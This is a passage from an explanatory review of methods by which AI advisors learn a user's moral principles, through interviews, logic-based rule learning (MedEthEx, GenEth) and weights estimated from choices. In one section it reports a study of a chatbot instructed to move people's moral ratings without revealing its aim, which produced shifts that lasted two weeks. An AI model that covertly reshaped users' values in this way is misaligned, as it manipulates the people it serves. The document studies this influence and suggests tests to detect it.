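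A language model can also analyse a conversation led by a human. For *Beyond Value Elicitation*, a researcher guided ten players, in two groups, through a role-playing game about a phishing scam, which uses fraudulent emails to trick people into giving away personal data. The players acted as themselves and wrote down the reasons for their decisions. In one scene, a concierge wants help setting up a secure email account, and the players have to decide whether to spare the time. Afterwards they discussed how their choices compared with what they do in real life.

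ChatGPT then read the records of the game and the discussion. The researchers had instructed it to act as an anthropologist and look for patterns and tensions in what each player did instead of assigning fixed traits. It wrote a profile of each player and used the profile to predict that player's answers to the ten yes-or-no questions about online privacy. It got 81 per cent of the answers right. A version given a description of the game but no anthropological instructions got 68 per cent right, and a version given only the players' records got 51 per cent.

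Ten people answered ten questions each, so the gap between the best two versions is about 13 answers. The study also doesn't report how accurate a program would be if it always predicted the most common answer. Several questions describe obvious risks, such as entering card details on an unfamiliar website that sells shoes at 70 per cent off. If about 80 per cent of the answers were "no", a program with no information about the players could have matched the anthropologist.

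One player with a background in law enforcement spoke confidently about online safety and often influenced the group, but deferred to the others when he was unsure. The anthropologist predicted only six of his ten answers. An interviewer would have the same difficulty predicting the answers of a user who describes her principles fluently but has rarely had to act on them.

### Approving a summary

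Researchers can test an interviewer's description of a person by making predictions from it, or by asking the person to read it and say whether it is right. Klingefjord and colleagues relied on the second method in 2024, when they had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

The chatbot usually began by asking what participants paid attention to when they made similar choices. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. If that failed, it could ask about a time the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could edit the card until satisfied.

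The cards are much more specific than the words on a menu. Two of the sample cards describe kinds of honesty. One is about noticing how the listener could misunderstand and choosing precise words, and the other is about saying what feels true to oneself even when that is risky. Someone with either value could tick "honesty" on a form, but two people who differed in this way might give a friend very different answers about his business plan.

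Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card, and 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. This shows that people like the cards, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not test whether a card predicts its owner's judgments. Approval alone is weak evidence that a card is accurate, since many people in the clipboard experiment defended the opposite of what they had written.

The format can also lose principles that people really hold. Someone who opened with "abortion is murder" could still reach a card, but a card lists things to pay attention to and has no place for a prohibition. Klingefjord and colleagues think such slogans cover up a more personal value. That may be true of some people, but others hold the prohibition itself as a principle, and an advisor that stored only the card would lose it. Participants were also describing how to respond to a stranger, and a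 person can be stricter with herself than with strangers. An advisor could keep the user's opening statement beside the card and ask her whether the card replaces it or only adds to it.

### When the interview changes the answers

A conversation can change the views it is meant to record. Several participants in the orchard study told Blair and colleagues that the model's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. On the construction view, a good interview is supposed to do this. But participants gave their test verdicts after the conversation. If the model suggested that picking up rubbish was respectful and a participant adopted the idea, it would appear in both the transcript and her verdicts, making her verdicts easier to predict. The system without reflection was not given that part of the transcript, so some of the nine-point advantage may come from participants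 adopting the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues could have measured this effect by collecting verdicts before the conversation as well.

The role-playing game had a similar effect. One player, who routinely used public Wi-Fi without worrying, learned about the risks while playing. When the questionnaire asked a few days later about connecting to free Wi-Fi at an airport, her answer reflected what she had just learned.

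Li and colleagues looked for such changes. For each test case, they compared people who had been interviewed with people who had written a paragraph, and saw no shift in the share who approved of stealing the bread. This rules out a strong push in one direction, but not changes that cancel out, such as ten people becoming stricter and ten becoming more lenient.

The clearest evidence that a short conversation can change moral judgments comes from a study of a chatbot instructed to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 people in Hong Kong eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated how immoral each was, from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, they discussed the situation with the chatbot for five minutes. After the other four, they chatted with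 a second chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. They rated the situation again after each chat, and 47 of them rated the situations once more about two weeks later.

The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. These are the average ratings for people who completed all three rounds:

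| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and some might have moved that way without it, because a person who gives an unusually high rating one day tends to give a lower one the next time. Teng and colleagues looked separately at the high and low ratings of situations followed by neutral chat. Neither group had changed significantly right after the chat, so the immediate effect of persuasion looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, these high ratings also fell, so some of the later drop in the persuaded ratings might have happened anyway, and the size of the lasting effect is uncertain.

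Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but do not report asking them directly.

The experiment does not show that an ordinary interview changes people's views, because it had no condition in which a chatbot discussed the moral situations without trying to persuade anyone. But the persuading chatbot's instructions were much like an interviewer's. It had to restate the situation neutrally, ask for the reasons behind the rating, offer a comparison, summarise and end with an open question. It also had to raise new considerations through questions, without revealing which way it was trying to move people's views. It brought up motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone when people had judged harshly, and foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role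 when they had judged mildly.

An interviewer could easily shift users' views without trying to persuade them. If a user judged the manager harshly, it would test the limits of that verdict by asking whether promoting the relative would be as bad if the owner had threatened to fire the manager. If a user judged the manager mildly, it would ask about the colleague who deserved the job. These questions separate principles well, but they also push both users towards the middle.

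### Testing whether an interviewer is neutral

A designer who claims that an interviewer is neutral should test the claim with a control conversation. Some users would have the moral interview, and others would chat about pets for the same length of time. Both groups would judge the same cases before and after. Opposite changes cancel out in an average, so the designer should look at how far each person's ratings moved as well as at the average change. If ratings typically move one point up or down after the interview but only 0.4 points after the chat about pets, the interview is changing people's judgments.

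Some changes are acceptable. The user who has to decide about her colleague's expenses may be glad that a question reminded her of loyalty. But if loyalty, like packaging on the restaurant menu, appears mainly in the profiles of users the program suggested it to, the program is supplying a principle that it will later present as the user's own.

The program can begin the interview with a few cases in fixed wording that the designer has tested, and record the user's verdicts before the model says anything of its own. This takes a few minutes and offers some protection, because the model's suggestions can't have influenced those verdicts. The open conversation can then explore her reasons.

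Asking again some weeks later helps to identify answers that reflected only a passing mood. It is worse at detecting the interview's influence, because the ratings in the Hong Kong experiment had not returned to their old level after two weeks. A user who gives the same answer twice may be repeating what she picked up from the interview. The program should therefore compare her later verdicts with those from before the interview. If they differ, it can show her both and ask which she stands by.

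## Deriving rules from judged cases by logic

Once a person has judged some cases, the program has to turn her verdicts into rules for cases she has not judged. One approach is to search for a logical rule that fits all the verdicts. MedEthEx, a program that gives ethical advice to health workers, does this, and Giubilini and Savulescu recommend it as a working model. A newer model by Donati and colleagues starts from the Exosoul scenarios and stores a separate rule for each answer.

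### Searching for a rule that fits the verdicts

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which starts with verdicts on cases and looks for a rule that would imply them. Deduction works in the opposite direction, starting with a rule such as "lying for profit is wrong" and working out what it implies for a case. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which applies inductive logic programming to legal decisions, describes the goal as a set of rules that explains the examples, given background knowledge. For a case about selling a faulty car, this knowledge might include the fact that the buyer ends up worse off.

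The woman who judged three lies condemned only the one about the faulty car. The program can start with the broadest rule, "every lie is wrong", and then add a condition to exclude the other two. Either "the listener ends up worse off" or "the liar profits" would exclude them. Unless the program asks her about another case, it will pick one for a technical reason, such as the order in which the designer listed the features.

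New cases can also show that an early rule was too broad. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, trained a customer service chatbot on a small set of invented conversations. In the first, the chatbot called a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer marked the answer unethical. From this one case the program derived the rule that every answer is unethical. The second conversation had an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so the program narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. After two more conversations, both of which appealed to the customer's emotions, it added the rule that spreading a false belief is unethical.

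### How MedEthEx learned its rule

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built MedEthEx for one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three prima facie duties bear on the decision: not harming the patient, doing the patient good, and respecting the patient's autonomy.

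The program scores each action on how far it satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction). Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous decision requires a good understanding of the situation and enough freedom from outside pressure and from inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

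In one training case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Anderson and colleagues treat his decision as fully autonomous and code the case like this:

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Doing good | −2 | +2 | −4 |
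| Respecting autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The experts' verdict is to accept. The program therefore has to learn that an action with the differences (−4, −4, 3) is preferable, and that one with the reverse, (4, 4, −3), is not. It learned from this case and three others:

| Refused treatment | Reason for refusing | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection | Religious belief | Accept |
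| Medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus | False rumours that it is unsafe | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | He has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on the face | Resignation, which the doctor puts down to depression | Try again |

Only the first refusal is fully autonomous. From these verdicts, MedEthEx learned when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. An action supersedes the alternative if at least one of these conditions holds:

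- It is better for autonomy by at least 3 points.
- It is worse by no more than 1 point for avoiding harm, 3 for doing good and 1 for autonomy.
- It is better for avoiding harm by at least 1 point, and worse for autonomy by no more than 2.
- It is better for doing good by at least 3 points, and worse for autonomy by no more than 2.

In ordinary language, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision.

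Suppose another patient refuses the same antibiotic because a neighbour told him it causes blindness. The stakes are the same, but his decision rests on false information, so accepting his refusal scores +1 for autonomy. Trying again is better by 4 points for avoiding harm and 4 for doing good, and worse by 2 for autonomy. That meets the third condition, so MedEthEx advises trying again, although none of its training cases had these numbers.

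Whoever codes a case therefore makes much of the moral judgment. A nurse who thinks the first patient's religious belief is an irrational fear would give his decision the same numbers as the second patient's. The program's advice would then be to try again, based on a rule derived partly from experts who had judged the opposite in his case.

### Why four cases were enough

The dilemma has 18 versions, since there are three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy. The four conditions settle all 18, mainly because the antibiotic case is so extreme. If a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, the worker should also accept one when less is at stake. The verdict on the antibiotic case therefore settles all nine versions with a fully autonomous refusal.

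Anderson and colleagues chose logic because they found that simple weights could not express how the duties relate. Two of their training cases show why. Call the weights of avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy *n*, *b* and *a*. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores higher only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is better by 2 points on each of the first two duties and worse by 2 on autonomy, so it scores higher only if *n* + *b* is greater than *a*. But then 4*n* + 4*b* is greater than 4*a*, so 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if *a* is positive. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum, but no such sum could give the experts' verdicts in both cases.

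The difficulty comes partly from the numbers on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 for autonomy instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for avoiding harm, 0.6 for doing good and 1 for autonomy would match the learned rule in all 18 versions. So the example shows that weights need a suitable scale, but not that they can't capture moral judgment.

### When one user is the teacher

The verdicts in MedEthEx came from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. A nurse who uses the program enters the details of a case, but not her own view of what is right. MedEthEx shows how Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor could derive a rule from verdicts, but it doesn't collect the user's own verdicts, which would make the rule personal.

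Anderson and colleagues trained the program only on cases where experts agree, and they thought an advisor should pass disputed cases back to the user. A personal advisor, trained on one user's verdicts instead of the experts', is most useful in those disputed cases, where the user's principles may differ from other people's. But the user may also find these cases harder to judge, which would make her verdicts less reliable as training material.

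A single wrong answer can change the advice for many cases. If a nurse clicks "accept" for the antibiotic by mistake, the program will advise her to accept every fully autonomous refusal. The program should repeat the question about that patient in different words before it relies on a verdict that settles half the possible cases.

Suppose instead that she would try again, because she thinks a dying man deserves one more conversation. The program can't assume she would do the same in milder cases, since she may well accept a religious refusal of a medicine that only eases a cough. It has to ask her about less and less serious cases until her answer changes. The four cases that worked for the experts would leave her rule incomplete.

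She also needs help with the coding. In MedEthEx, the user answers questions about the case, and an interface built with ethicists' knowledge converts the answers into levels for each duty. A user deciding whether to report a colleague's padded expenses has no such interface, and the relevant duties may not appear on any existing list. A language model could propose the levels, but she should see them, because whether a harm is coded as "some" or "severe" can determine the advice.

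The Andersons later built GenEth, a more general program that starts without a list of duties and builds one in conversation with an ethicist. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the program's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of them had worked on the project and agreed every time. Without her answers, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions also came from the cases used to train the program.

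The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which Anderson and colleagues had built MedEthEx. A majority still supported the program on every question. But if even trained ethicists differ on this dilemma, an expert rule will misrepresent some users, which is a good reason to ask users for their own verdicts.

### Storing one rule for each answer

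Donati and colleagues do ask the user about scenarios, and their model turns an answer into a rule of the form "in this setting, with these options, choose this one". They call such a rule a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when dropped.

The designers first describe the setting as a list of true-or-false features. The park with the ripe fruit is private property with nobody watching. It has a barrier, the barrier is open, and there is something desirable inside. They then rate each option from 1 to 5 on how strongly it involves consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms and personal experience. They rate taking a piece of fruit (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it (5, 2, 5, 4).

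The user chooses an option and rates her reasons on the same four scales. Suppose she takes the fruit and rates her reasons (1, 5, 1, 5). The program checks whether they resemble the designers' description of taking it. For each reason it notes the smaller and the larger of the two numbers, then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

| Reason | User | Designers | Smaller | Larger |
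|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequences for herself | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal experience | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | | 9 | 12 |

The similarity is 9/12, or 0.75, which is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the program accepts her answer. It stores the rule that, in a setting like the park, she chooses the option described as (1, 4, 1, 3) over the one described as (5, 2, 5, 4).

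This formula fills a gap in the team's 2024 paper. There, Donati and colleagues left the check to an "oracle", a step that decides whether a person's reasons fit the scenario, without explaining how it would work.

### Whose reasons count

Suppose a man leaves the fruit only because the owner may want it, and rates his reasons (5, 1, 1, 1). The designers described leaving the fruit as (5, 2, 5, 4). If we pair the numbers by position, the smaller ones add up to 8 and the larger ones to 16. The similarity is 8/16, or 0.5, and the program stores nothing.

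His answer is coherent, because he cares about the owner and gives no weight to what society expects. The designers, however, assumed that someone who leaves the fruit also cares about social norms. The program rejects his answer because he disagrees with them about what leaving the fruit means, so his profile loses one of his clearest principles.

A less thoughtful answer can pass. Someone who leaves the fruit and gives every reason a 4 gets a similarity of 14/18, or 0.78. This person may have clicked the same button four times, yet scores higher than a man who knows exactly why he left the fruit.

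The check is also sensitive to small changes in the designers' description. Donati and colleagues suggest that taking fruit would conflict less with social norms if the park were public, so they would change its description from (1, 4, 1, 3) to (1, 4, 3, 3). If the woman who took the fruit gave the same reasons there, her similarity would fall to 9/14, or 0.64, and the program would reject her answer, although taking fruit from a public park is easier to defend.

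Even when the program accepts an answer, it stores the designers' numbers instead of the user's. Two people who leave the fruit, one mostly out of respect for norms and the other mostly out of concern for the owner, can both pass the check and end up with identical rules. Asking for reasons was supposed to show how they differ in cases such as when some of the fruit is rotting on the ground, but the stored rules leave out that difference.

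Donati and colleagues allow a designer to lower the threshold until the program accepts every answer, or to use a separate description of the options for each user. A simpler improvement would be to store the user's own ratings beside the rule and ask another question when the similarity is low. The program could ask the man whether he would take the fruit if he knew the owner didn't want it. If he says yes, his answer would reveal something the designers' description would have hidden.

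### Reaching a case the user has not judged

If a new situation matches one stored rule exactly, the program applies that rule. Most situations won't, and Donati and colleagues let whoever builds or configures the system decide what the program does then. The program could do nothing, pick an option at random, or look for a rule with a similar setting or similar options.

For settings, they suggest counting the features that differ. In this invented example, the designers describe taking and leaving with the same numbers in all three situations:

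| Situation | Private property | Nobody watching | Barrier | Barrier open | Something desirable | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the park | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Take it |
| Colleague's charger in a busy office | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Leave it |
| Apples on a neighbour's unfenced lawn | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? |

The apples differ from the fruit in two features and from the charger in only one, so the program advises leaving them. Most people would say that the apples are much more like the fruit. The program places them closer to the charger because it counts one fact, the open gate, twice, as "barrier" and as "barrier open". If the designers replace these two features with one, "open gate", the apples are equally close to both stored cases and the program gives no answer.

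The features can also make very different situations look the same. An open till in an empty shop is private property with nobody watching, an open barrier and something desirable inside. All five features are the same as in the park, so only the description of the options can stop the program from treating the money like the fruit. Donati and colleagues expect systems to include fixed legal limits, which should prevent advice to steal, but those limits would not prevent the same mistake in lawful cases.

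When the options differ, the program can look for a stored rule whose options all appear among the new ones, and recommend the earlier choice. This works badly if a new option is better. Suppose a user had to choose between keeping quiet and telling a friend about a lie that damages the friend's reputation, and she said she would tell the friend. In a later case, she could also ask the liar to own up. The program would still recommend telling the friend, although she has never judged a case that included the third option.

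Removing an option can also change which of the remaining ones a person picks. Donati and colleagues mention someone who picks an apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but a peach when the pear is missing. They therefore warn against assuming too early that people choose consistently from one set of options to another.

The paper's longer example concerns a digital assistant that manages its user's place in a queue and must decide whether to swap with a person in a wheelchair. The designers describe swapping as (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing as (4, 4, 2, 2). If the user chose a similar option in a similar setting, the assistant swaps. The example shows how a stored rule could lead to an action, but the paper reports no data, so we don't know how many real answers would pass the similarity check or how often the program's choices would match its users' own.

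### When verdicts or rules contradict each other

A user may give different verdicts on two cases that the program records identically. The woman deciding about her colleague's expenses might report a stranger who took €2,000 but not a close friend who did the same. If the program records only the amount and whether anyone warned the colleague, these cases have the same description.

GenEth treats this as a sign that its description may be incomplete. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ either in a feature the program hasn't recorded or in the degree of one it has. The program prompts for the missing difference and adds it to the list. For the woman's two verdicts, it would add friendship.

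That method works well when experts have already agreed on the verdicts. With a single user, one verdict may be a mistake or a lapse. If the woman would disown the favouritism, adding friendship to her profile would turn a lapse into a rule. The program should therefore ask her whether the difference ought to count. If she can't name a difference, it should ask her to judge both cases again before it invents one.

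Donati and colleagues assume that people are consistent in similar situations. When a helpful person acts selfishly, they presume that something interfered with the person's usual disposition, but their model has no procedure for finding out what. If the same setting and options produce opposite answers that both pass the check, the model contains two incompatible rules, and the designer has to choose between them.

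Rules can also conflict when every verdict behind them is right. GenEth used six cases about when a car should take control from its driver to derive five conditions, any of which makes an action preferable. One is that the action does better at keeping the car in its lane, and another is that it does better at preventing a collision. If a driver has left the lane to avoid a bale of hay, and the car's system would steer back into the lane towards the bale, taking control is preferable by the first condition and leaving the driver alone is preferable by the second.

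Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle derived from so few cases can't cover every interaction. Before giving advice, a program can detect this kind of conflict by testing whether the rule makes each action preferable to the other. If it does, the program should ask the user for a verdict and learn from it. Here, a verdict in favour of the driver would restrict the lane condition to cases where following it does not cause a collision.

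Courts have a similar problem when earlier decisions conflict. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) discusses ranking such decisions by the level of the court or by date, and also mentions decisions that a court made in ignorance of a binding precedent. A user has no higher court, but a program could give priority to her later verdict, or to the one she gave when she knew more. Dates alone are a poor guide, since she may have given the later verdict in a hurry. If she judged the second expenses case without remembering the first, the program should show her both.

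### Exceptions and readable rules

Most everyday principles have exceptions. The pharmacist may believe that she should never supply medicine without a prescription, until the program describes the regular customer whose heart medicine has run out. If she decides that this customer should get the medicine, inductive logic programming treats her verdict as a counterexample, so the program has to add a condition to the rule, such as "unless the customer would be in danger".

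Dyoub and colleagues write rules of this kind as defaults, which apply unless the program has information that an exception holds. This lets the program reach a conclusion without checking every possible exception, but it also treats missing information as evidence that no exception holds. If the pharmacist doesn't mention that the customer has a heart condition, the program will assume there is no danger and advise her to refuse. The program should ask about any known exception that would reverse its advice.

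Donati and colleagues' model stores the exception as a rule like any other. It keeps "refuse" for the ordinary customer and "supply" for the heart patient, and compares each new customer with both. It will apply the exception to a diabetic who has run out of insulin only if the designers have described the diabetic and the heart patient in similar terms. The team hopes to represent exceptions more directly, with rules of the form "do one thing unless a certain condition holds, in which case do another".

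Users also need to understand a rule before they can correct it. A nurse could hardly judge MedEthEx's original condition about being worse by no more than 1, 3 and 1 points, though the rule makes sense once someone has translated it into ordinary language. GenEth translates its rules automatically and links each part to the cases behind it. If a user objects to some advice, the program can show her the verdict that led to it, and she can decide whether that verdict or the rule is wrong.

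A rule from the dispositional model is easy to trace because it comes from one answer. The user can recognise "I took the fruit", but the numbers (1, 4, 1, 3) will mean little to her. She also can't tell from her answers which new situations the program will treat as similar. Thirteen scenarios produce at most thirteen such rules, with no general principle for her to accept or reject.

Donati and colleagues plan to try inductive logic programming next, in which a program would use each stored rule as an example to learn how to choose in new cases. This could give the user a few general rules instead of a list of separate answers. It would also carry over any mistakes in the designers' descriptions, and the program would learn nothing from the man who left the fruit for its owner, because it discarded his answer.

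## Estimating weights from choices and putting them in words

A rule learned by logic has to fit every verdict, even a careless one, whereas a statistical model allows for some mistaken answers. The model uses weights, as Savulescu and Maslen's form does, but the program estimates them from the user's choices, so the user doesn't have to enter them.

### From choices to weights

The man whose friend shows him a hopeless business plan can criticise the plan or praise it. The program scores both options on each criterion and calculates the differences. Suppose criticism scores 2 points higher than praise for honesty and 1 point lower for sparing feelings. If the man's weights are 1.2 for honesty and 0.8 for sparing feelings, the weighted differences add up to (1.2 × 2) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.6.

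The logistic function turns this sum, *s*, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where e is about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 or 0 as the sum becomes very positive or very negative. A sum of 1.6 gives 0.83, so under the model, the man would criticise the plan about five times in six.

The program estimates the weights by finding those that make the man's actual choices most probable. His weights of 1.2 for honesty and 0.8 for sparing feelings give a probability of 0.83 that he criticises the plan, while a rival pair of 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.55. Criticising the plan therefore favours the first pair by about 3 to 2, and praising it favours the rival pair by 0.45 to 0.17. The program multiplies these probabilities over all his answers, so a single slip shifts the weights without overriding the evidence from his other answers.

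The size of the weights also depends on how consistently he chooses. Doubling them to 2.4 and 1.6 leaves honesty one and a half times as important as sparing feelings, but raises the probability of criticism from 0.83 to 0.96. If a man's choices never deviate from his priorities, larger weights always fit his answers better, and the estimates grow without limit. Programs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights.

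### Criteria that always go together

Suppose the program has asked this man only about tax returns, insurance claims and expenses. In every case the honest option was also the legal one, by the same number of points. A weight of 1.2 on honesty and none on legality then fits his answers exactly as well as 1.2 on legality and none on honesty, because only the total of the two weights matters. Praising the business plan is dishonest but legal, so here the two sets of weights lead to different predictions:

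| Honesty | Legality | Sparing feelings | Sum | Probability that he criticises the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest for the even split in the last row. The program would then predict criticism with a probability of 0.60, although nothing in the man's answers supports that split. Asking him about one case that separates honesty from legality would help, and so would asking which of the two he cares about, but another hundred questions about tax would not.

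The problem is much worse when the program reads dilemmas in ordinary language. It typically converts each option into a long list of numbers that represent the meaning of the text, and two options differ in nearly all of them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model that produces 4,096 numbers, and twenty choices are far too few to estimate a weight for each. They give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard choice model lacks this background knowledge.

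Some principles can't be learned from single choices. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe someone who cares mainly about sharing benefits equally and slightly favours family. When this person has to choose whether a cousin or a stranger gets one particular benefit, equality gives no reason to pick either, since it depends on who gets the others. The answer reflects only the slight preference for family, so the program learns to give the family everything. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons would reveal the person's commitment to equality. The questionnaire has to include questions about the overall pattern, such as whether it would matter if the cousin got the benefit every time.

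### Showing people what their choices imply

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to supply the missing background knowledge. Their method finds a short list of named dimensions on which the options differ, and then estimates one weight for each:

1. The program picks 100 pairs of options from a collection of dilemmas.
2. A language model lists five general reasons why someone might prefer each option in a pair.
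3. It merges similar reasons into themes and condenses the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends.
4. It compares options in pairs on each dimension, and the program turns these comparisons into scores.
5. The program finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best matches the scores on each dimension, which allows it to score new options.

For everyday moral dilemmas, the resulting ten dimensions were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference.

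The researchers then tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. For the dilemmas, the question was "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" In each study, one group only made choices. For the other two groups, the program followed each choice with three sentences about the dimensions on which the options differed most, such as "You value Tradition Adherence".

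People in one of these groups could affirm or remove each sentence, and people in the other could change its strength on a five-level scale. For dilemmas, the scale ran from "downplay" through "are neutral about" to "prioritize". The program averaged the responses for each dimension and moved its estimated weights towards that average.

After a single choice, everyone who picked the same option saw the same sentences, because the program derived them from the differences between the two options. If the chosen action was much more traditional than the alternative, the program suggested that the person prioritised tradition, even if tradition had nothing to do with the choice. The person's corrections were meant to catch such mistakes. In the tax example, the man could settle what his choices had left open by removing "You value legality". This works only if he knows his own reasons and doesn't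 keep a sentence because it is more flattering.

To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of a person's choices and predicted the remaining one, repeating this for each choice. They also showed each person in the two editing groups one profile that included the edits and one based on choices alone, and asked which was more accurate. Finally, everyone rated two predictions about new cases, one from each version of the model. In the choice-only group, the comparison was between the ten named dimensions and ten random directions through the 4,096 numbers. These are the results:

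| Group | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the edited profile | Gain in rating of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: choices only | 8.1 | – | 1.46 |
| Dilemmas: affirm or remove | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Dilemmas: choose a level | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Films: choices only | 6.8 | – | 2.17 |
| Films: affirm or remove | −0.7 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| Films: choose a level | 2.6 | 1.37 | 0.52 |

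Preferences and ratings used six-point scales. A positive number means that the edited profile did better or, for the choice-only groups, that the named dimensions did. Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the small loss of accuracy for films.

The named dimensions helped most, with a gain of 8.1 percentage points, or between one and two more correct predictions per 20 choices. Editing added roughly one more for people who could affirm or remove sentences about dilemmas, and half of one for those who chose levels. The benefit of editing was largest after the first few choices and shrank as the program collected more. An advisor could therefore ask for corrections early in the questionnaire and then let the user answer the remaining cases without interruption.

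People preferred the edited profiles even when editing did not improve accuracy, most clearly in the affirm-or-remove group for films. The table overstates the accuracy gains for the profiles people saw, because the researchers later used data from other participants to choose how strongly the edits should count. With the original settings, editing raised accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points for films. All of these gains except the 1.8 could easily be due to chance. People may have liked the edited profiles because they recognised their own corrections in them.

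Twenty choices also give only a rough picture of a person. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the procedure on invented people who cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions and chose with some randomness. In the affirm-or-remove condition, the program correctly predicted 59 per cent of their choices on dilemmas before it used the edits and 63 per cent afterwards. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

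### What the ten dimensions leave out

The ten dimensions cover 15.1 per cent of the variation between the options in the dilemmas, and the ten for films 14.6 per cent. The 4,096 numbers also reflect subject matter and wording, much of which is probably irrelevant to anyone's verdict, so the remaining 85 per cent doesn't measure how much the program missed morally. By the researchers' figures, even the ten directions that capture the most variation would cover only about 26 per cent for dilemmas. Those directions have no names, and they predicted people's choices no better than the named ones.

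*What's in My Human Feedback?* also supports using a short list. It analysed seven collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers and found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of what opaque models could predict from these data. Giving each person separate weights on some of the features improved the predictions.

The content of the list is a bigger concern for a moral advisor. The list has no dimension for harm, fairness or loyalty, and "moral integrity" covers honesty, personal ethics and consistency. Telling people that they prioritise moral integrity doesn't help them decide whether to report a colleague. The researchers selected the ten dimensions from a larger set by how much the options varied on each, but a consideration can be morally decisive even if it seldom varies. An advisor could add criteria its user has named, such as friendship in the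 expenses case, and have the language model score the options on those too.

Asking participants which option is "more ethical or understandable" also makes their choices hard to interpret. Someone may find it understandable that an exhausted nurse skips a form and still think it wrong. A choice could reflect either judgment, so the estimated weights mix what people approve of with what they would excuse.

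### Whether people add up weights

These methods assume that people judge by something like a weighted sum. The interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* give reasons to doubt this. Twenty people thought aloud while deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Afterwards, most said that giving each feature a weight best described their approach, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

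Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. One considered only whether a patient had any dependent children, rather than how many, explaining that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two.

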